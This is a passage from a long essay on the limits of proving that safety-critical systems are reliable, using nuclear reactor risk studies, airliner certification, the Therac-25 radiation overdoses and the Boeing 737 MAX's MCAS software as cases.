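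The estimate drew on two plants. In 1978 a review committee led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but found that the team had considerably understated the uncertainty and had not dealt properly with fires, earthquakes and human error. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped through it, but a control-room instrument led the operators to believe the valve was shut. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread the situation and reduced it to a trickle. About half the core melted.

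Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. Rasmussen's team had concluded that small leaks and operator error mattered more than people thought, though it had not identified a sequence in which operators misread an instrument and so turned off pumps they needed. Wellock, the NRC's historian, remarks in *Reactor Safety Study* that the accident that destroyed the reactor also saved the team's report. Afterwards the NRC returned to risk estimates like those in the report and used them mainly to find weak points.

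The accident is weaker evidence about the figure of 1 in 20,000. American commercial reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years by then, so if the figure was right, the chance of a core melt in that time was 400/20,000, or 2 per cent. That makes the estimate look optimistic. But the study allowed that its probabilities could be wrong by a factor of five, and at 1 in 4,000 the chance rises to nearly 10 per cent. *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400* compared the accident with the study's estimate for a release of that size and concluded that the two were consistent. American power reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another core melt, though the plants and operator training changed after 1979.

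The accident did the public little harm because the containment building held. Fewer than 20 curies of radioactive iodine-131 escaped, out of 66 million in the reactor. The accident could probably have been avoided if someone had passed on information about similar malfunctions at other plants. Afterward, the NRC set up an office to collect reports of such malfunctions.

### Weinberg's trans-science

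Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, had already doubted that an experiment could settle a number like 1 in 20,000. In his 1972 essay *Science and Trans-Science*, he gave the name trans-science to questions of fact that science cannot answer. An experiment could decide them in principle, but nobody could carry it out.

One of his examples was the effect of very small doses of radiation. A laboratory would need about 8 billion mice to find out directly whether a dose of 150 millirems raises their mutation rate by half a per cent. Another example was the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. Measuring that directly would take something like 1,000 reactors running for 10,000 years.

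Weinberg thought scientists had a duty in such disputes to make clear where the science ended, because beyond that point the public had as much right to a view as they did. The cooling hearings dealt with some questions that science could answer and some that it could not. Researchers could use LOFT to test whether water reached a hot core, but they had no experiment that could establish how often a core would need it.

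### One failure in a billion hours

John Downer, who studied the Aloha accident, has raised this problem for airliners as well as reactors. Regulators commonly require a critical system to average a billion hours between failures. A single test system would take over 114,000 years to run that long, and even a run without failures would be weak evidence. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one failure per billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take about 340 years.

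Engineers close the gap with redundancy, which means providing spare parts or systems that can take over when one fails. If two pumps each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a certain period, and they fail independently, the chance of losing both is

0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001, or 1 in 100 million

A laboratory can establish the first figure in a reasonable time, and multiplication supplies the second.

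The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the pumps fail independently. Suppose that 1 per cent of pump failures have a cause that disables both pumps, such as a flood or the same maintenance error. The chance of losing both is then about 0.0001 × 0.01, or 1 in a million, which is 100 times the original figure. To justify the original figure, engineers would have to know that shared causes account for far less than one failure in 10,000, and they would need to observe an enormous number of failures to measure that.

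*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) collects cases in which backups failed together. In 1982, volcanic ash clogged all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 over the Indian Ocean, and they stopped. The industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as a faulty instrument. Nobody had considered ash. The engines restarted when the aircraft descended below the ash cloud. In 1989, the tail engine of a DC-10 exploded and its fragments cut all three hydraulic systems. In 1996, the guidance computer on the first Ariane 5 rocket shut down because a number was too big for it to handle. Its backup, an identical computer, had just shut down for the same reason.

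Reactors have had the same trouble. In 1975 a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was using a candle to look for air leaks and accidentally set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety, and nearly disabled the safety equipment of one reactor.

Tests of separate parts must also represent real conditions. To find out whether an engine can survive a flock of birds, for example, testers run it at full power and fire dead birds into it from a cannon. The birds are freshly killed, because thawed birds have lost moisture. Experts still dispute the number, kind and speed of the birds the test should use. Downer does not blame carelessness for this, since testers can never list every condition that might matter.

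### Why airliners are reliable anyway

This reasoning implies that nobody could build an airliner that meets the requirement, or know that they had. But airlines have flown the common types for so many hours that their service records can be used to check the regulators' predictions, and the records mostly confirm them. According to figures that Downer quotes, a person taking one random flight a day would need 19,000 years to reach an even chance of dying in a crash, which is a risk of about one in ten million per flight.

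Downer's explanation is that regulators rely on the known reliability of earlier airliners, not really on the tests and calculations in the application. They check that the new airliner differs from earlier ones only in ways that should do no harm. This works because of design stability. Manufacturers have been refining the same basic airframe for about seventy years. They introduced electronic flight controls and composite materials only after air forces had used both for decades, although adopting either sooner would have saved airlines fuel.

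Service experience also improves the design. Investigators find out why an aircraft failed, and makers correct the fault in that type and its successors. The historian Edward Constant calls this recursive practice. The lessons tend to be very specific, such as how cracks grow between rivets in a certain pattern in salty air, so they are useful only if the next aircraft is built similarly.

If Downer is right, the industry learned over decades, and from many deaths, how reliable one kind of aircraft is, but not how to predict the reliability of complex machines in general.

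### Concorde as a test case

Concorde, the supersonic airliner that flew passengers from 1976 to 2003, went through much the same approval process with a very different design. It had a triangular wing, a nose that tilted so the pilots could see the runway, and a skin that air friction heated on every flight. Although Concorde had only one fatal crash, near Paris in July 2000, the 14 aircraft that entered service made only about 50,000 flights in all. That is about 200 times the risk of a fatal crash on an ordinary airliner.

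A single accident leaves the true rate very uncertain. The 95 per cent range runs from about 1 in 9,000 flights to 1 in 2 million, but even the lowest rate in that range is five times that of ordinary airliners. The cause of the crash also supports Downer. The aircraft ran over a strip of metal, which burst a tyre, and a piece of the tyre struck the wing and ruptured a fuel tank. Concorde's wing gave little lift at low speed, so the aircraft took off unusually fast, which put great strain on its tyres. The tyres had failed more than fifty times before the crash, and in several cases debris had pierced a tank. The makers had improved the wheels and tyres after one such incident in 1979, but they reinforced the tanks only after the crash.

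Downer concludes that regulators should have refused to approve Concorde because too much of it was new. This is harder to accept as a general rule, because it would also have grounded the first jet airliners and prevented anyone from gathering the experience that later made jets safe.

### Why reactors lack this evidence

In 2011 the world had about 400 working power reactors. Even if all of them had run since the mid-1950s without an accident, they would have accumulated about 200 million hours of operation, far short of the three billion needed. The reactors also differ greatly. Some use ordinary water for cooling and others use heavy water or gas. Each type has gone through several generations, and builders adapt individual plants to local flood and earthquake risks.

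After Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, nuclear experts said those reactors were too different from others for the accidents to be strong evidence about reactor safety elsewhere. They had good grounds, especially with Chernobyl, which had no containment building. But Downer replies that if a meltdown in one design tells us little about the safety of other designs, thirty years without a meltdown also tell us little about them.

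He infers that reactors are probably less reliable than their regulators calculate, and that their reliability is less well known. The worldwide record also suggests lower reliability. He cites estimates of one serious meltdown in every 1,300 to 3,600 reactor-years, roughly 6 to 15 times the rate in the Reactor Safety Study. However, the study covered only American water-cooled plants, and their record since 1979 is closer to its figure.

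Downer advises governments to plan for reactor accidents as though they will happen. They would study the consequences of a meltdown as well as its probability, prepare for larger evacuations and reconsider putting several reactors on one site, where an accident at one can spread to its neighbours, as it did at Fukushima. *Rational Accidents* (Downer, 2024) extends the argument to other technologies whose failures can be catastrophic, including deep-sea drilling platforms.

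### Software that must almost never fail

Two papers from 1993 reached a similar conclusion about the programs that control aircraft and reactors. One of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, showed that testing could not establish failure rates as low as one in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli also rejected a popular form of redundancy, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the computer takes a majority vote. The benefit depends on the versions failing independently, and an experiment to confirm that would take as long as testing the whole system. Different programmers also tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had put 27 separately written versions of one program through a million tests, and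 found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if they failed independently.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London asked what a reasonable person should believe after a clean test, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose that we know nothing about a program's failure rate beforehand and treat all rates as equally likely. If it then runs for t hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another s hours is

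t / (t + s)

After 10,000 hours, or about 14 months, without a failure, the chance of another 10,000 failure-free hours is 10,000/20,000, or one half. The chance of another billion is about 1 in 100,000. To have even odds of a billion more failure-free hours, we would have to observe a billion first, or start with other grounds for being nearly that confident.

Those grounds might come from a simple design, a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification, or long use of the same program in the same conditions. Littlewood and Strigini thought such evidence could support a somewhat stronger claim than tests alone, but not nearly as strong as one failure in a billion hours. They advised designers not to build systems whose safety depends on software that reliable.

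### Utility, physics and margins

Vincenti, the aeronautical engineer who wrote about the Stanford propellers, held that engineers want useful results more than true theories, so philosophers' doubts about tests seldom trouble them. Constant similarly observed that "most of our stuff works most of the time". Both are right about most engineering, including propellers, but Downer answers that "most of the time" is not good enough for a reactor. In the example of the two pumps, a small mistake about shared causes made the answer wrong by a factor of 100, and the test results would not have revealed it.

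Reactor engineers have a stronger reply. Their case never rested on statistics alone. Reactors can release large amounts of radioactivity only if the fuel melts, and fuel melts only if it isn't cooled enough. Engineers can therefore protect against a large release without foreseeing every chain of events that might cause one. They provide several ways to remove heat, assume the worst when calculating the margins, and put a strong building around the reactor in case all of that fails. At Three Mile Island, the operators did something the analysts had not foreseen, and the building contained the result.

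Engineers can also test some of this physics on a complete reactor. In April 1986, a team in Idaho switched off the main cooling pumps of the experimental reactor EBR-II at full power, with its automatic shutdown disabled. The core heated up and expanded, which slowed the splitting of atoms, and the reactor shut itself down without damage. A test like this covers every fault that leads to the same loss of flow, including faults nobody has thought of.

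Physical arguments of this kind rule out some failures, but they still depend on assumptions about the plant and its surroundings. At Fukushima, the tsunami flooded backup generators that the safety case had assumed would fail independently. Three cores melted, and radioactive material escaped the containments.

Even the understanding of the cladding's physics has needed correction, because researchers have since found new ways in which cladding becomes brittle. The NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems (ECCS) Cladding Acceptance Criteria* explained these findings and proposed replacing the old limits of 2,200 °F and 17 per cent. In March 2016 the agency's staff asked the commissioners to adopt a new rule (McCree, 2016, in *Draft Final Rule*), but those limits were still in the regulations in July 2026.

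### New reactors without a service record

Many of the reactors that companies now want to build would be cooled by gas, molten salt or liquid metal instead of water, and few have close predecessors in commercial service. Governments have been trying to license them faster. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the NRC to decide within 18 months on any application to build and operate a new reactor, and to finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. The order also called for faster approval of designs that the Energy or Defense Department had tested, without the NRC re-examining risks those departments had already addressed. A companion order set a goal of starting up three test reactors by 4 July 2026.

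In September 2025 Britain and the United States agreed to let their regulators use each other's safety assessments, aiming to review a reactor design in about two years. Two months later a British government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton complained that regulators and companies were spending heavily on very small reductions in risk. It recommended a single lead regulator and clearer limits on how much safety work the law requires. The government accepted the recommendations in principle.

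These changes can remove duplicated work, and some of the delay they address had little to do with safety. But a British regulator who reads an American assessment gains no evidence from service, because the Americans had none either. The case for a new design still consists of tests, models and physical arguments, and a shorter review leaves less time to find any false assumptions in them.

Test reactors help most with understanding the physics, as EBR-II did. They add almost no statistical evidence about accident rates, because three reactors that each run for a year without an accident show only that the rate is probably below one accident per reactor-year.

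Even familiar reactors are changing in ways that weaken the old evidence. American utilities want to use more highly enriched fuel and leave it in the reactor for longer. The 2026 review of the cooling criteria discusses the danger that such fuel will break up and scatter in a loss-of-coolant accident. A petition to the NRC, described in the Federal Register in 2025, proposed replacing the temperature and oxidation limits with limits on the share of fuel rods that may burst, set at 1 per cent in a small break and 10 per cent in a large one.

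Makers of small reactors hope to mass-produce them in factories, which would give nuclear power some of the design stability that aviation has. But a thousand identical reactors would have to run for 60 years without a core melt to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is no higher than the 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year that Rasmussen's team calculated in 1975. Operators could report useful information about smaller faults much sooner, provided that the makers kept the design the same and the operators shared what they found.

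## The Therac-25 radiation machine, 1985 to 1987: repairs without a diagnosis

Reports from operators are useful only if the maker takes them seriously. Between June 1985 and January 1987, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), told three of the four hospitals involved that this was impossible. AECL was a government-owned company whose main business was nuclear reactors. It had installed eleven of the machines, five in the United States and six in Canada.

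Nobody held an official inquiry. The fullest account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), which draws on lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. Leveson is the computer scientist who compared software with steam boilers.

### Two beams and a turntable

The Therac-25 fired a narrow beam of electrons. For tumours near the skin it used a weak beam, which magnets swept across the treatment area to spread the dose. For deeper tumours it used a beam about 100 times as strong, which struck a target that turned the electrons into X-rays. A cone-shaped filter then evened out the X-rays and absorbed many of them.

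The equipment for both modes sat on a turntable that the computer rotated. In a third position, called field-light, the turntable put a mirror in the beam's path so that an ordinary light could show the operator where the beam would fall. The machine was not supposed to fire in this position, so AECL had installed no instrument there to measure the dose.

A typical treatment delivered about 200 rads, the unit then used for absorbed radiation. If the strong beam came on with the wrong equipment in its path, it could deliver roughly 100 times that dose to a spot the size of a small coin in less than a second.

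AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, had separate electrical circuits that monitored the beam, and mechanical interlocks that stopped the machine from operating in a dangerous state. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

### How the Therac-20 hid the fault

AECL and a French partner, CGR, had made the Therac-20 by adding a computer to a machine that hospitals already used without one. The computer made the machine easier to use, and the old safety hardware stayed in place. One programmer later wrote the Therac-25's software over several years, starting from the program for an even older model and reusing routines from the Therac-20.

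*Software Assumptions Failure Tolerance* (2016) argues that people assumed the Therac-20's software had no faults because it had injured nobody. The software contained one of the faults that later killed patients treated with the Therac-25. Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, discovered this in 1986. His Therac-20 blew fuses up to three times a week whenever new students began using it, and then ran normally for months. Borger worked out that the students were triggering the fault by editing the treatment screen in unusual ways. Each time, the protective circuits had kept the beam off.

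The Therac-20's good record was therefore evidence about the software and the interlocks together. AECL kept the software and removed the interlocks, so the record no longer applied. The blown fuses could have warned the company, but nobody had recognised them as a sign of a software problem. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) compared mathematical models of the two machines and found the older one strictly more robust, because its interlocks stopped the operator from turning on the beam until the filter was in place.

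Rocket engineers made a similar mistake a decade later. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015), which discusses both cases, points out that the guidance software that failed on the first Ariane 5 came from Ariane 4.

### Marietta, Hamilton and Yakima, 1985

The first overdose was on 3 June 1985 at the Kennestone centre in Marietta, Georgia. A 61-year-old woman recovering from breast cancer surgery felt intense heat and told the technician that the machine had burned her, but the technician said this was impossible. Two weeks later she had a burn on her chest and a matching one on her back, where the beam had left her body. Tim Still, the hospital's physicist, eventually estimated the dose at 15,000 to 20,000 rads. She lost her breast and the use of her arm.

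Still had asked AECL whether the machine could fire an electron beam without spreading it. Three days later the company's engineers said it could not and changed nothing. He also told colleagues and a professional organisation about the case. He told Rose (1994), in *Fatal Dose*, that AECL then telephoned to warn him that such talk was libel unless he had proof.

On 26 July a woman in Hamilton, Ontario, was having treatment for cervical cancer when the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed "P", for proceed, as operators routinely did, and the same thing happened. After five attempts the machine locked itself. An AECL technician later estimated the dose to her hip at 13,000 to 17,000 rads. She died of her cancer in November. Had she lived, she would have needed a hip replacement because of the radiation.

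This time AECL accepted that something was wrong and sent an engineer, who could not reproduce the fault. The company suspected one of three small switches that signaled the turntable's position to the computer. Its engineers wired in the suspected fault and found some real weaknesses. A single broken connection could leave the computer unable to determine the turntable's position, and a locking pin could engage when the turntable was far out of place. They changed the position signals so that the computer could still determine the position if one switch failed, and had the software check that the turntable was moving when it should be.

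In September AECL told hospitals that the new arrangement was safer "by at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. But it told the FDA, which regulates medical devices, that it could not be firm about the cause of the accident. Leveson and Turner suggest that the company may have multiplied the small chance of a switch failing by the chances of other safeguards failing. At best, such a calculation would show that a faulty switch was much less likely to give the computer wrong information. Even if the repair had eliminated switch faults, the whole machine could have become 100,000 times safer only if those faults had caused all but one in 100,000 of its overdoses, and AECL had no evidence that they had caused any.

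The claim made the next overdose harder to recognise. In December a woman developed a striped burn on her hip after treatment in Yakima, Washington, on a machine with the new modifications. The staff looked for other explanations and x-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes, but the wires did not match. David Judd, a physicist there, told Rose that the letter about the repair had persuaded them that "it couldn't be the machine".

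When the hospital wrote to AECL anyway, the company replied with two pages of technical reasons why the Therac-25 could not have caused the injury, and added that there had apparently been no similar cases. AECL made no further changes. The hospital recorded the cause as unknown. The patient survived after surgery and skin grafts.

### Tyler, 1986: the fault that needed fast typing

The Therac-25 at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients over two years without a serious accident. By the 3/n rule, that record showed only that the risk was below about 1 in 170 per patient.

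On 21 March 1986 the operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed that the patient needed electrons, moved the cursor up and changed the letter to "e". The screen showed that the settings were verified, so she turned on the beam. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received 6 units of the 202 prescribed. She pressed "P" to proceed. The intercom was broken and the video monitor unplugged, so she did not know that the patient had felt a violent shock and was trying to get up. He had received perhaps 16,500 to 25,000 rads, and died five months later.

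Malfunction messages were so common that operators had stopped worrying about them, and one clinic reported about 40 on some days. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, the manual did not explain message number 54, and AECL had expected to use such messages only during its own development work. Two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day, could not reproduce the malfunction, and suggested that the patient had received an electric shock. According to Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, AECL also said it knew of no other overdoses. An independent firm found no electrical fault, and the hospital put the machine back into use on 7 April.

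Four days later the same operator made the same correction while treating a man with skin cancer on his face. Malfunction 54 appeared again, and he died within three weeks. Hager took the machine out of service. The operator remembered exactly what she had typed, and the two of them worked together until they could reproduce the message, which they found depended on typing speed. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it the next day until Hager explained that he had to type faster.

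The fault worked as follows:

1. The operator typed "x" and moved to the bottom of the screen, which the program treated as the end of data entry.
2. The program looked up the beam settings for X-rays and began adjusting the magnets that steered the beam, which took about eight seconds.
3. The operator went back, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom within those eight seconds. The program was meant to look for changes while it adjusted the magnets, but a mistake in the code made it stop looking after the first one.
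4. A separate part of the program read the new letter and moved the turntable to the electron position.
5. The screen and the turntable were now set for electrons, but the beam was still set for X-rays. The software apparently never compared them.

The beam was so intense that it overwhelmed the instruments measuring it. They then gave a low reading, so the operator thought her patient had received too little radiation.

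Only someone with a lot of practice was likely to type that fast, and a tester entering data carefully would have missed the fault however long they tested. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use.

AECL's first remedy was a letter asking hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape over the contacts. The letter did not mention overdoses. The FDA judged it inadequate because it gave no reason for disabling the key.

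### Yakima, 1987: the counter that returned to zero

On 17 January 1987 an operator at Yakima moved the turntable to the field-light position to check that a patient was lined up correctly. He then gave the "set" command, which should have returned the turntable to the treatment position, and turned on the beam. The patient should have received 86 rads in all but got an estimated 8,000 to 10,000. He died in April, though he also had terminal cancer.

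AECL's engineers again could not reproduce the accident. They spent a week on the hardware, then examined the software and found a different fault from the one at Tyler.

While the machine waited for the operator to finish setting up, the program ran through the same steps several hundred times, adding one to a counter on each pass. Another part of the program checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. The programmer had apparently meant any other number to stand for "check needed". But the counter occupied one byte of memory, which can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255. When the program added one to 255, the counter returned to zero and the program skipped the check.

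If the operator gave the "set" command at that moment, the machine could fire with the turntable still in the field-light position. AECL corrected this by storing the same non-zero number on every pass instead of adding one.

This helps explain why engineers kept finding nothing wrong. If the command came at a random point in the count, it would coincide with zero about once in 256 attempts. An engineer who repeated the right sequence 100 times would have about a 68 per cent chance, (255/256)¹⁰⁰, of missing the fault.

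Rose states that the same fault caused the Hamilton accident and the first one at Yakima. Leveson and Turner are more cautious, since nobody can now establish which errors were responsible. But the two Yakima patients had similar striped burns, and both overdoses came from a machine that already had the switch repair, so the repair did not prevent this kind of accident.

### The risk analysis

AECL had analysed the machine's safety in March 1983 with a fault tree, the method Rasmussen's team used for reactors. AECL assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to "Computer selects wrong mode", without justifying either number.

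The analysis assumed that testing had already reduced programming errors, and left out any that remained. It counted only computer errors caused by broken components or random disturbances such as stray particles. At Tyler and Yakima, people died because the computer correctly carried out faulty instructions. The analysis excluded errors of this kind, although its labels suggested that it covered them.

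No practical amount of testing could have confirmed failure probabilities that low. Kroll, Smart and colleagues warn in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) that accepting such figures from a manufacturer without question creates a false sense of control.

Leveson writes in *The Therac-25* (2017) that in every software accident she had investigated or read about over 30 years, someone had used a risk calculation to persuade decision-makers that the accident could not happen. She was looking only at accidents, so this does not show how often such calculations are right. She and Turner accepted in their 1993 article that fault trees are valuable for finding the ways a machine could fail.

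AECL's later safety analysis was more useful because the analysts admitted what they did not understand. AECL hired an outside consultant to read the most critical parts of the code. The consultant found no dangerous errors in the parts that spread the beam and set its energy, but that code was too complicated for the inspection to give much confidence. AECL therefore protected both functions with interlocks that did not depend on the computer.

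### What regulators and users did

To sell the Therac-25, the company only had to notify the FDA and show that the machine was substantially equivalent to one already on the market, so the agency had never examined it as it would a new drug. This route relies on the record of earlier products, but the Therac-25 lacked the hardware that had made the older machine safe.

Once a machine was sold, the FDA depended on the manufacturer to report deaths and serious injuries. Hospitals did not have to report anything. The agency did not hear about the Marietta accident until after the accidents at Tyler, which it learned of from the Texas health department. It then acted quickly, declaring the machine defective on 2 May 1986 and requiring AECL to submit a plan for correcting it.

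Canadian officials had understood much of the danger earlier. After the Hamilton accident, the physicist Gordon Symonds reviewed the design for the Canadian Radiation Protection Bureau. In November 1985 the bureau asked AECL to make the machine shut down fully after a dose-rate error, so that operators could not just press "P". AECL only reduced the number of retries allowed from five to three. The bureau also asked for an independent turntable sensor, as the hospital's consultant had recommended, but AECL did not fit one.

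Such a sensor, wired to block the beam, would probably have prevented the 1987 overdose at Yakima, when the turntable was in the wrong position. It would not have prevented the overdoses at Tyler, where the turntable was in the electron position shown on the screen. Symonds told Rose that stopping the machines would have meant telling patients they could not have their treatment. That was a real harm, but officials were weighing it without knowing how many patients the machines had already injured.

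Hospital physicists did much of what the maker, AECL, should have done. They compared accidents by telephone, formed a user group in 1986 and began a newsletter. Before treating any patients with its Therac-25, Princess Margaret Hospital in Toronto installed its own device to cut off an excessive dose. When Vancouver's clinic described an interlock it had added, AECL called the interlock redundant. In March 1987 the users met with AECL and the regulators in Toronto and took one day to agree on a list of changes.

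By then the FDA had rejected several versions of AECL's plan. The company had no proper test plan for the software, and the agency insisted that it repeat rigorous tests after every change. Meanwhile, hospitals kept using the machines. AECL's first plan, in June 1986, already included a circuit that would shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software did. According to AECL's quality assurance manager, the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented the last Yakima accident, but AECL had not yet installed them. In February 1987 the FDA and Canada's health ministry had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine treatment, and this advice stood until August.

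The final plan included the shutdown circuit, the turntable sensor, clearer messages and more than twenty other software changes. Ed Miller of the FDA wrote that he could not be certain all the dangerous software faults were gone, but was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic results. The shutdown circuit could work even if engineers did not know every fault that could cause a dangerous pulse, because they knew what such a pulse looked like. Leveson and Turner conclude that correcting each software fault as it appeared had not made the machine safe. The same concern applies to training AI models against the failures already observed.

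### Reporting and software rules after 1987

The accidents showed how little the FDA learned from hospitals. GAO's *Medical Devices* (1989), testimony by Congress's audit office, reported that only about a quarter of the manufacturers the FDA expected to hear from filed reports in any given year. Another GAO study found that the FDA knew of fewer than 1 per cent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures that devices caused in hospitals. In 1990 Congress required hospitals and other health-care facilities to report as well.

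Better reporting would have helped after Marietta, when the other hospitals did not know that anyone had been hurt. It would have helped less at Yakima, where the hospital reported its first burn but AECL did not believe the report. At Hamilton, AECL believed the report but repaired the wrong thing. Feedback corrects a machine only if someone reports the failure, the maker believes the report, and an investigation finds the cause.

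The 1990 law also let the FDA regulate how companies design devices. Under rules that took effect in 1997, makers had to validate their designs, including the software, and analyse the risks. The FDA later attributed 242 recalls between 1992 and 1998 to software failures. In 192 of them, a change made after the product first went on sale had introduced the defect.

Leveson and Turner called the FDA's response to the Therac-25 impressive, given how little experience the agency had with computerised devices. By 2017 Leveson considered the follow-through weak. She complained that the FDA put more effort into collecting reports of radiation accidents than into preventing the accidents, and noted that patients were still receiving overdoses from newer machines.

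## The Boeing 737 MAX, 2017 to 2020: keeping an aircraft in service after the first crash

Hospitals kept using the Therac-25 while its maker looked in the wrong places for the cause of the overdoses. Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a good idea of the cause within days of the first 737 MAX crash, off Indonesia in October 2018. They let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing prepared a correction, and a second MAX crashed in much the same way less than five months later. The two crashes killed 346 people.

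### Why Boeing added MCAS

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was its twelfth derivative. Boeing wanted larger, more efficient engines to compete with the Airbus A320neo. The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing mounted the engines higher and further forward. When the nose was high, the engine housings produced lift ahead of the centre of gravity, which tended to raise the nose further. Regulations require the controls to feel steadily heavier as a pilot pulls towards a stall, the point at which the wing loses its lift, but on the MAX they would have become lighter.

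Boeing dealt with this through software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). A small vane on the side of the nose measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. When the reading was too high, MCAS swivelled the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. Daniel Carey, then president of the American Airlines pilots' union, told Congress that the purpose was to make the MAX feel like earlier 737s, so that airlines could spend less on training. His testimony appears in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

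Boeing first designed MCAS for steep turns at high speed, which airline pilots hardly ever make. It could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees, and only if a second instrument also measured strong acceleration. In 2016, test flights showed that the aircraft needed help near a stall at low speed too. The tail has less effect at low speed, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It also dropped the acceleration condition, because a slow approach to a stall produces no strong acceleration. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, describes this as a change from a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive one.

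Dropping the acceleration condition probably mattered as much as the extra movement. Previously, two different instruments had to agree before MCAS acted, but now one faulty vane could set it off. The MAX had a vane on each side, and MCAS read only one on any flight. A pilot could stop MCAS with a switch on the control column. But if the vane still gave a high reading five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS moved the tail again. Two such movements, if uncorrected, would take the tail close to its limit.

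### How certification missed the hazard

The FAA delegates much of its certification work to employees of the manufacturer, as most aviation authorities do. The Joint Authorities Technical Review did not object to this in principle, but it found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge for itself whether Boeing's certification work was adequate. It also found that the FAA office overseeing Boeing may have had too few specialists. Dominic Gates of The Seattle Times reported that FAA managers had pushed their safety engineers to delegate assessments to Boeing and approve the results quickly.

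Boeing never sent the FAA certification documents on the increase in MCAS's power, according to an aviation news service's summary of a report by the Transportation Department's inspector general (AIN, 2020). The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the increase, but key certification engineers did not, and neither did the officials who decided how much training pilots would need.

Boeing did not update its safety assessments to match the design either. When the FAA certified the MAX in March 2017, the table describing what would happen if MCAS failed still used the earlier limits. Boeing had finished analysing combinations of failures before it changed the software, and decided it did not need to repeat the analysis. It had considered a false reading from one vane, but left this out of the analysis on the basis of "engineering judgment". It also judged repeated activation to be no worse than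 a single activation. After the first crash, Boeing told the FAA all this and maintained that none of it had broken the rules. The FAA reached the same conclusion in its own review.

Boeing classed an MCAS failure as "hazardous", one step below "catastrophic". Engineers told The Seattle Times that even the lower rating should have led Boeing to use more than one sensor, as Devlin Marier reported for Bloomberg. Boeing was counting on pilots to respond to a failure, and FAA guidance suggested that a pilot should recognise and react to an unwanted movement of the tail within four seconds. In 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to do so in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA or the airlines.

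Even a successful test would have been weak evidence, because test pilots are not representative of airline pilots. A faulty vane also set off other warnings, including a false stall alarm, which a crew would have to interpret at the same time. In early 2016 Boeing removed the description of MCAS from the draft pilots' manual, so most crews did not know the software existed.

### What the old 737 could and could not prove

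A manufacturer that modifies an approved aircraft must show that the changed parts, and any parts they affect, meet current standards. Unaffected parts can meet older standards, some of which dated from 1967 for the MAX. The rule relies on design stability, which Downer credits for the safety of airliners. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the process worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their combined effect. When FAA staff asked how all the changes together would affect pilots, Boeing replied that the guidance did not require it to consider this. The FAA accepted the answer in January 2016.

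An old approval could also remain in effect after the reasons for it no longer applied. In 1997 the FAA let an earlier 737 keep a single run of rudder cables through an area that fragments of a broken engine might hit. It did so because Boeing had not made the engines more dangerous or altered the surrounding structure, and it warned that new engines would prompt another review. The MAX had new engines, and in a February 2015 letter the FAA told Boeing it had still not shown that the rudder controls were adequately protected (letter published with the record of a hearing, U.S. House of Representatives, 2020). FAA managers later accepted the design over the objections of some of the agency's specialists.

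According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing also cited the good record of similar software on the KC-46, a military tanker. The tanker's version compared two sensors, so its record was poor evidence about the MAX's version, which used one. AECL had made the same mistake when it relied on the record of the Therac-20's software.

### Lion Air Flight 610 and the notice to pilots

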